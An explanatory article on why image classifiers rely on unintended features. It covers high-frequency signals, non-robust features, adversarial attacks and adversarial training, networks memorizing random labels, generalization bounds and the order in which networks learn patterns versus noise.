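# High-frequency components, random labels and adversarial examples as explanations of feature bias in neural networks

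## What a network can see in an image and what it can fit

Feature bias is a neural network's systematic reliance on some predictive properties of its input over others, especially properties its designers did not intend it to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that seems to recognize cows but fails when a cow stands anywhere other than on grass. Three findings about image classifiers seem related to such failures. The networks can use image detail that people barely see, they can fit labels that a researcher has assigned at random, and a tiny change to an image, computed for the purpose, can make them answer wrongly. These networks have high capacity, which means that training can make them fit many different assignments of labels to images. High capacity could explain all of these behaviors, because it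 might lead the networks to absorb whatever predicts the label, intended or not. This explanation combines several claims that experiments can test separately, and parts of it have good support.

### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this label through a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, and adjustable numbers called parameters determine the result. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, slide small grids of parameters (kernels) across the picture, so each kernel detects the same pattern at every position.

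Stochastic gradient descent trains a network starting from random parameters. The training program runs a small batch of labelled images through the network, and a loss function measures the mismatch between the outputs and the correct labels as a single number. The gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower that number. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch, going through the whole training set many times.

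Studies in this literature often use the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. The standard version of ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

Training error is the share of training images that the finished network misclassifies, and test error is the same share on images held back from training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the generalization gap as the difference between training error and true risk, the probability of misclassifying a new image from the same source. Researchers can't compute the true risk, so they use test error to estimate it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), one network trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified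 all of the training images and 89% of the test images, a gap of 11 percentage points.

A test of this kind measures performance only on images from the same source. Researchers usually split one collection at random into a training and a test part, which makes the test data in-distribution. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or were made in a different way. Geirhos and colleagues show why the distinction matters with a toy problem in which a network must tell stars from moons. In their training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all solve the original task, so no in-distribution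 test can show which of these rules a network has learned.

### A four-pixel image

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes from pixel to pixel. Smooth areas such as a clear sky are low-frequency, and fine detail such as fur is high-frequency. Take an "image" of four pixels in a row, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

(0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49) = 0.5 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 0.01 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

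The constant part has the lowest possible frequency. The alternating part has the highest that pixels can represent, since nothing can change faster than from each pixel to the next. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture in this way, as a sum of striped wave patterns of every fineness and direction, and gives the strength of each wave and the position of its stripes. The inverse transform adds the waves to recover the picture. Setting all waves finer than some cut-off to zero before transforming back gives the low-frequency component of the image, which looks like a blurred copy. Keeping only the finer waves gives the high-frequency component, and the two components sum to the original.

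The sign of the alternating part can encode the class, so that images of class +1 are (0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49) and those of class −1 are (0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51). A computer can read the class without error, but a person would probably see plain grey, depending on how small the pixels look. The stripes have a contrast of 2% (the brightness difference divided by the sum). *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, a study of an inherited optic nerve disease, reports that 15 observers with normal sight had a peak sensitivity equivalent to a contrast threshold of about 0.65%, for stripes at roughly two cycles per degree of visual angle. Stripes that broad would be visible at 2%. Sensitivity falls for finer stripes, and Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) note in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* that people perceive nothing at the limit of visual acuity, even at 100% contrast.

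The class is also easy to reverse. Subtracting 0.02 from the first and third pixels and adding 0.02 to the others turns a perfect example of class +1 into a perfect example of class −1.

### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, where y is the label of x, either +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small change to the input can reverse that relationship.

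In the four-pixel case, the stripes give the feature f(x) = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) / 0.04, which always equals the label, so its usefulness is 1, the maximum. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can shift f by 0.08 / 0.04 = 2, which reduces the usefulness to −1. Suppose that images in class +1 also have an average brightness of 0.6 nine times in ten and 0.4 otherwise, with these proportions reversed for class −1. Brightness, rescaled to +1 and −1, then has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which the same adversary can reduce only to 0.6. Brightness predicts the label less accurately than the stripes but is more robust to the adversary, and it is the feature a person would use.

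An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by a perturbation computed to make the network give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the success of such small changes to the way their effects add up across inputs. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the results, then changing each input by ε in the direction that favours the wrong answer moves the sum by ε · m · n. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, compared with four in the toy image.

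Their account was a reply to earlier guesses that blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. They also showed that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, is vulnerable to adversarial examples. A model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on adversarial ones, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range. High capacity is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, though it may still affect which ones a deep network has.

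### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Instead of adjusting the parameters to lower the loss, as training does, FGSM holds them fixed and changes the image. It computes how the loss depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Against a classifier that relies on the stripes, an FGSM step of 0.02 changes (0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49) to the reversed image, (0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51).

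A deep network's response is nonlinear between the original image and the edge of the budget, so FGSM's single large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times from random starting points around each of several images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The final losses were close together, which suggests that PGD seldom misses a much worse perturbation that a gradient-based attack could find. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 85.6% to 10.7% under FGSM and 0.3% under PGD,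 with a budget of about 0.03.

For each batch, adversarial training attacks the current network to find perturbations that increase its loss, then updates the parameters to classify the perturbed images correctly. It attacks the updated network afresh for the next batch. Mądry and colleagues describe this as choosing parameters that minimize the greatest loss any permitted perturbation can cause. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on clean images. Ilyas and colleagues interpret adversarial training as a way to stop the network from learning non-robust features. In the four-pixel world, the attack makes the stripes point to the wrong class, so the network can learn only from brightness.

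### Capacity, shortcuts and feature bias

Capacity is the range of input-label assignments that a network can be trained to fit, and it depends on more than the network's size. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) defines effective capacity as the set of functions that a model and its training procedure can reach on some dataset. This set may be much smaller than the set of functions the model's parameters could express. A network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training set exactly. The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues had 1,649,402 parameters, more than 27 for every image in the dataset.

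When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD), the networks ended up giving the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks had worked. Larger networks could learn to resist the attack. The researchers' explanation is that a boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

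A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. The standard example is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations like this one, which exist in the world, from those that careless data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The survey uses "shortcut" only for a network's actual use of a spurious correlation. Spurious and non-robust are different properties. A lake in the background is spurious, but it fills half the picture, and no change of 0.02 per pixel will remove it. The four-pixel stripes are non-robust but might not be spurious, since they could predict the class in every dataset.

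Feature bias is hard to measure because the cue a network prefers when two cues conflict may not be the one it depends on in ordinary pictures. Well-known earlier experiments combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that ImageNet networks mostly followed the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they scrambled local shape by shuffling small patches. A more modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62% with the same architecture, which is evidence against the idea that a network's size determines which features it relies on.

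### The claim in three links

Stated as a chain of causes, the claim about capacity has three links:

1. A network can fit almost any assignment of labels to images.
2. The images contain signals that predict the label and that people do not see or do not intend.
3. Training gives the network no reason to prefer the intended signals.

If all three hold, unintended features should routinely appear in trained networks, along with failures on out-of-distribution data. Ilyas and colleagues rely on the last two when they argue that ordinary training makes "no distinction" between robust and non-robust features and will use any that lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues proposed high-frequency components as the unseen signal and tied them to both random labels and adversarial examples. In a plain-language article with the same title, Wang (2020) adds that networks can use high frequencies simply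 because training gives them no incentive to use only low ones, without any particular preference for high ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels, which makes it hard to maintain that training reaches only a small part of what an architecture can express. If it did, the architecture's nominal capacity would explain little. But many functions can fit the same training data perfectly, and the result doesn't show which of them training will find.

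Some adversarial examples seem to exploit no feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, blind spots specific to one set of trained parameters. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that vulnerability can have causes other than non-robust features.

Finally, there is good evidence that training itself favors some features over others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial datasets with two features and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. When one feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the other agreed only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude, networks relied on the second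 feature more than the optimal classifier would. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers and was small in purely linear models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts the distinction and notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity; earlier work has equated it with low frequency, with few linear pieces in the decision boundary, or with a short description.

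A bias towards available features does not necessarily lead a network to use unintended ones. In the four-pixel world, brightness varies ten times as much as the stripes, so a network might well use brightness, the feature a person would choose, even though the stripes predict the class perfectly.

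## Networks that fit random labels

The capacity argument starts from the claim that a network can fit almost any assignment of labels to images. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a variant of the randomization test from statistics, which compares a result on real data with the result on a copy whose structure the researcher has destroyed. They trained the same networks on six versions of the data:

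- True labels: the original dataset.
- Partially corrupted labels: with probability p, separately for each image, a class drawn at random replaces the label.
- Random labels: a class drawn at random replaces every label.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixel positions, the same for all training and test images.
- Random pixels: a different random rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian: noise with the mean and variance of the original images, in place of every picture.

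The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so each image had the same arbitrary label on every pass and a network could memorize it. The researchers used the same learning rate schedule and other optimizer settings as for the true labels. In most of these runs they switched off the regularizers, which are added to training to keep a network from fitting noise.

They used small versions of two convolutional architectures, Inception and AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. Without regularizers, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

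| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks had learned nothing that helped them classify new images. On random labels the loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly, and the total training time grew only by a small constant factor. Networks began to fit the random-pixel and Gaussian images sooner than real photographs with random labels. The researchers guessed that noise images are easier to separate because they lie farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

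ImageNet was harder because it has far more images and classes. A larger Inception network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels with its settings unchanged. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as the 0.1% expected from guessing.

With partially corrupted labels, the CIFAR-10 network fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while its test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing. At intermediate levels, it therefore memorized the wrong labels and still used the correct ones to classify new images. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) models this case mathematically. Some training labels follow a rule and the rest are random, and the paper analyzes separately how well one model memorizes the random labels and how well it applies the rule to new inputs.

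### The effect of regularizers

Zhang and colleagues examined three common regularizers. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, and data augmentation trains the network on cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured copies of the images. Regularization made a modest difference on true CIFAR-10 labels, where Inception's test accuracy ranged from 85.75% without regularization to 89.31% with random cropping. On ImageNet, removing all three regularizers lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but restoring augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%.

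Regularizers mostly failed to prevent memorization. With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and the deeper MLP still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the shallower MLP fitted 99.21%. Only AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also reached 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, but only after the researchers trained for more epochs and changed a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. They concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small generalization gap. This conclusion concerns default settings. Since weight decay kept AlexNet from fitting the random labels, a stronger penalty might have stopped the other networks too, perhaps while lowering accuracy on true labels.

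### A network with 2n + d parameters that fits any n points

Zhang and colleagues also proved that even a very simple network can fit arbitrary labels. Take n different inputs z₁, …, zₙ, each a list of d numbers, and any n target values y₁, …, yₙ. The network has one hidden layer of n rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

c(z) = w₁ · max(a·z − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ · max(a·z − bₙ, 0)

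All n units share the same d input weights a. Each unit has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, so the network has 2n + d parameters. The proof sets these parameters in three steps.

1. Choose a so that the projections xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different. A direction fails only if it is perpendicular to the difference between two of the inputs. There are finitely many such differences, so almost any random direction works. Number the inputs in order of their projections.
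2. Put one threshold below each projection and above the previous one: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ.
3. Solve for the output weights. The first input lies above only the first threshold, the second above the first two, and so on. The equations c(zᵢ) = yᵢ therefore form a triangular system whose diagonal entries xᵢ − bᵢ are all positive. Such a system always has exactly one solution, one weight at a time.

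Suppose that three inputs have projections 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, −1 and 1. The equations are:

- 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1, so 3 + 0.5w₂ = −1 and w₂ = −8.
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so 5 − 12 + 0.5w₃ = 1 and w₃ = 16.

Flipping a label changes the weights but never makes the system unsolvable. The researchers cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers. For 50,000 training images the construction needs 102,352 parameters, about a sixteenth of the number in their small Inception network. (One output is enough for ten classes if the targets are the numbers 0 to 9.)

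The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but gradient descent might never find them. It also shows why one shouldn't infer much from a perfect fit. This network reduces every image to a single number, a weighted sum of pixels with arbitrary weights, and determines the label from that number. Between and beyond the training points, its output is unrelated to the labels. In the example, the output is −4 at a projection of 2.5 and 11 at a projection of 4.

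### Capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small language models can store. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, the units in which such models process text, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits, and no general pattern can shorten it. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the data using the model's predictions. The saving, compared with 704 bits per sequence, is the amount the model has memorized.

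Storage grew with the size of the dataset until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the content of some 35,700 random sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss solutions that store more. They also depend on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to its own small models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

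By either figure, memorizing random CIFAR-10 labels takes little of the small Inception network's capacity. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per network parameter. Image networks may store information less efficiently than language models, but this one probably still had much unused capacity.

Morris and colleagues found that, as the dataset grew, a model trained on real text began to improve on new text only once the data exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information among examples. But generalization can't always require more data than a model can store, because the Inception network could memorize a full set of random labels and still classified 85.75% of new images correctly when trained on true labels.

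### How the classical bound becomes empty

Classical learning theory guarantees a small generalization gap by limiting the flexibility of the model class, the set of all models that training could return. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility as the ability to fit coin tosses. Give each of n inputs a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 at random, and find the model h in the class H that agrees best with these labels. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the best agreement, averaged over all possible tosses:

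R(H) = average over σ of [ maximum over h in H of (1/n) · (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ]

If the models output +1 or −1, the quantity maximized is the share of labels that h matches minus the share it misses. Consider two inputs and a class of two models, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. Half the time the two tosses agree, so one model matches both labels and the class scores 1. Otherwise each model matches one label and misses the other, so the class scores 0. The complexity is the average score, 0.5, and with 50,000 inputs it would be about 0.004. A class that can fit every labelling always scores 1, so its complexity is 1 for any number of inputs.

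Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) state the standard bound for two-class problems in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 · √(log(2/δ) / 2n).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. The bound is useful for the class of two constant models, whose true error can exceed their training error by at most about 0.022. For a class that fits every labelling, the bound on the true error is 0 + 1 + 0.018 = 1.018, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the same observations hold for related two-class problems. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way, are uninformative for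 the same reason.

The argument also covers measures that don't depend on the size of the model class. Without regularizers, the gap between Inception's training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Any bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the images is the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points and can't explain a gap of 14. Uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced, fails in this way because it doesn't depend on the actual labels.

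### Does the result require a new theory?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that it does not. Older theory includes bounds that ignore the size of the model class. One of them, the countable hypothesis bound, starts from a prior P, a weighting of all possible models chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h then satisfies

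true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

This guarantee depends on the prior weight of the model that training returns, not on the weights of other models in the class. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, a model that compresses to a small file gets a strong guarantee, even if the class contains many others that would fit noise.

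This bound separates true labels from random ones. A model that reproduces 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels must contain their 166,000 bits of information, so the square root is at least 1.07 and the bound correctly guarantees nothing. On true labels, a network with no training errors gets a guarantee of less than 20% error if it compresses to about 5,800 bits, or some 700 bytes. Even large networks can get such guarantees. Wilson cites a 2022 calculation by Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

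Wilson also reproduces the behavior with simpler models. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between inputs, fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even with some labels altered, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are altered. In his view, these models and large neural networks all combine flexibility with a bias toward simple solutions.

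Sterkenburg and colleagues agree that the experiment contradicts no theorem. Limited capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data, but a flexible class can still do well on particular kinds of data. They object to simplicity as an explanation. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class, whereas the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the individual model, which depends on the language used to describe it. A model with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. Compression bounds are tight only if models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and the bounds do not justify this assumption about the data.

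Despite this objection, the 16.6% figure still holds as a guarantee for one trained network, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs should produce compressible networks. These bounds are also of limited use for explaining feature bias, because they all concern new data from the same source, and a shortcut such as location in the stars-and-moons example can have a short description too.

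*Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, adopts the working hypothesis that the training algorithm selects among the models that fit the data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues had already shown how this works in linear models, where stochastic gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. But a small norm did not predict good generalization. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one kind of preprocessing lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

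In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study generalization without a training algorithm. They analyze a learner that picks a network at random from all parameter settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but it shows how well networks generalize when the learner has no preference among those settings. They prove that if a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and the learner picks from networks of larger width W and depth D, the error shrinks in proportion to wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples, apart from logarithmic factors and constants. This is because a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, so the settings that do so take up far more of the parameter space than settings that fit the training data but generalize badly.

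Their theorem also allows for a share ε of corrupted labels. The error bound is then of order Wε, which is useful only when ε is well below 1/W. With entirely random labels, no small network explains the data, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The result supports Wilson's view that a large class can itself favour simple solutions, but the theorem has to assume that a small explanation exists, which is again an assumption about the data.

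### What networks learn from random labels

Training on random labels can help a network learn faster later. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued on 25,000 different images. In one setup, the network learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can by itself speed up later learning, but the advantage remained when the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage.

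Maennel and colleagues trace much of the effect of training on random labels to the first layer. The principal components of a set of image patches are the directions in which the patches vary, ranked by how much they vary. For inputs with a Gaussian distribution, the researchers prove that the first layer's weights come to vary along the same directions across many training runs. The proof uses the symmetry of the random labels and random starting weights, which favour no direction, so any preferred direction must come from the images. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed approximately the same alignment with both real and random labels.

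To test whether this alignment causes the faster learning, the researchers drew new first-layer weights at random with the same pattern of variation. In a simple network, these weights recovered almost all of the advantage. The researchers then computed starting weights for three convolutional layers from the images alone. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% for ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the lead had shrunk to three percentage points (56% compared with 53%).

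With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, pre-training instead slowed the second stage. Many units in the later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding when the data changed, which left less of the network available for the new task. Wider layers reduced the problem. Even when pre-training sped up the second stage, the pre-trained network ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than a network trained from scratch.

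Networks that memorize the same labels still compute different functions. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 copies of a convolutional network that differed only in their random starting parameters. They did this separately for true labels, one fixed set of random labels, and random pixels. Each network outputs a probability for every class. Attri and Guth measured disagreement by taking the uncertainty of the 20 networks' average prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The difference is zero when all 20 networks give the same probabilities.

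With true labels, disagreement was low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more as each became more confident. Their answers on new images depended largely on their starting parameters. They still disagreed less than 20 equally confident networks choosing classes independently would, so some common tendency remained. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed almost as much as independent networks would.

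Attri and Guth also counted how often a network had to see each example before it reached 95% training accuracy. With a constant batch size, the results for n training examples followed the formula

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n.

The value of a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. If b is 75,000, a randomly labelled image needs about 59 presentations in a training set of 3,125 images but only about 36 in the full set of 50,000. The researchers find this surprising, because one random label carries no information about another, and they conclude the network does not memorize the examples independently.

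Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b, where a is a constant number per example and b is about 75,000 whatever the task. A simpler explanation may be that b is the number of presentations training needs to get started. A larger dataset would then spread these presentations over more examples, without any example making another easier to memorize. Attri and Guth do not identify a mechanism. They ran each configuration once and offer the formula only as a description of their measurements.

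### From the ability to memorize to actual memorization

Networks can memorize random labels, but this does not show that they memorize real ones. Memorizing is the only way to reach a low loss on random labels. With real labels, a network can instead learn patterns that many images share, and networks tend to fit simple patterns before noise. The agreement among the 20 networks trained on true labels also suggests that they had found something in common. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports a difference inside the networks. The inner layers had low rank after training on true labels, meaning that a few independent directions accounted for most of what they computed, and much higher rank after training on random labels.

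Becker and colleagues looked for memorization during ordinary training. They gave each ImageNet training image a second label, chosen at random from 100,000, and added a single layer to the end of a vision transformer to predict it. Only this layer learned from the random labels, while the rest of the network trained on the true classes. By the end of training, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer failed on top of an untrained network, so its capacity can't account for the result. Accuracy was close to 0% when the added layer used the first transformer layer's output, and it improved with depth.

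The trained network therefore kept enough detail to tell most of its training images apart, even though it only had to sort them into 1,000 classes. This does not show that it used the detail to classify them, because a network could represent an image's peculiarities and still base its answer on features shared across the class.

A second experiment comes closer to a causal test. The researchers penalized the network whenever the added layer could predict the random labels. On ImageNet, this lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. The improvement disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels on every pass, so that there was nothing to memorize. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the penalty left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy.

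Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the training data cover each class. The features that a class's images share are likely to be real if there are many images, but some may be accidental if there are few, and a network that cannot use individual details has to rely on these accidental features. In line with this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset. It also helped considerably when they added wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them.

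The penalty did not remove all memorization. Applying it only to the last of the twelve layers made random labels easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Applying it to every layer suppressed the predictions in all layers but eliminated the gain in test accuracy.

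## What a network learns first

Even a network that can memorize every training image usually learns what the images of a class have in common, in large part because gradient descent tends to fit shared patterns in fewer steps than it needs for individual exceptions. So by the time memorization starts, the network already classifies most images through those patterns.

### Real data and noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or on Gaussian noise instead of images. On MNIST they mostly used perceptrons with two layers of 4,096 hidden units, and on CIFAR-10 a small AlexNet-style convolutional network.

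To test whether some examples are easy for every network, researchers trained a perceptron 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data with new starting parameters and a new order of examples. They then counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If a network stored each example separately, all of them should be about equally hard. With real data, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With noise images, the error counts varied about as much as they would by chance if every example were equally likely to be misclassified. With random labels on real images, they varied somewhat more than chance would produce, so even there the networks used some shared structure.

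The researchers also measured how strongly each example influenced the loss later in training, using a network with two layers of 16 units and 1,000 digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. A few examples had a large influence when the labels were real, but nearly all of them did when the data was random, as one would expect if the network had to learn each one individually.

The order of learning shows up most clearly when only some of the labels are wrong. Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training set. With random labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted much of the noise, and then fell. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, put numbers on this for a perceptron with two layers of 512 units. They gave a share of the MNIST training images a wrong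 label, drawn evenly from the other nine digits, and repeated each condition ten times:

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true class after 5 epochs | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

After five epochs (passes through the training set), the network's predictions still differed from most of the wrong labels it was training on. The network began to memorize these labels around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 it reproduced 96% to 98% of them.

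Even with 80% wrong labels, the true class is the most common label for each digit, at 20% compared with about 9% for each of the others, so the network can still learn a shared pattern. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every label wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had learned the only regularity left, that an image never carries its true label, so learning patterns first does not guarantee learning the intended ones.

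Networks do not always learn the general rule before they memorize wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that language models trained on additions with some false answers gave the correct answer to nearly all of the falsified sums by step 4,000, and memorized the false answers only later. But in the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models quickly reached 100% training accuracy, fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones, and improved on new problems only much later. Perhaps the rule in those tasks is harder to extract than the individual answers are to store.

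### Capacity, dataset size and regularization

More capacity did not always make memorization more harmful. Arpit and colleagues came close to their best validation performance on clean MNIST with 4,096 hidden units per layer, but they needed larger networks to get the best performance when the training set included noise examples. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. They did not see this relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

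They also found that networks needed more epochs to fit a larger dataset perfectly, and that the increase was much greater for noise than for real data. This looks like a sign of pattern learning, since a new real example partly repeats the old ones. But the result depends on the training settings. Attri and Guth saw the opposite trend with a constant batch size. When they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, that trend disappeared for larger sets of random-pixel images, and the networks did not fully memorize the three largest sets within 100 epochs. True labels take fewer presentations to learn, which is better evidence of pattern learning than either trend.

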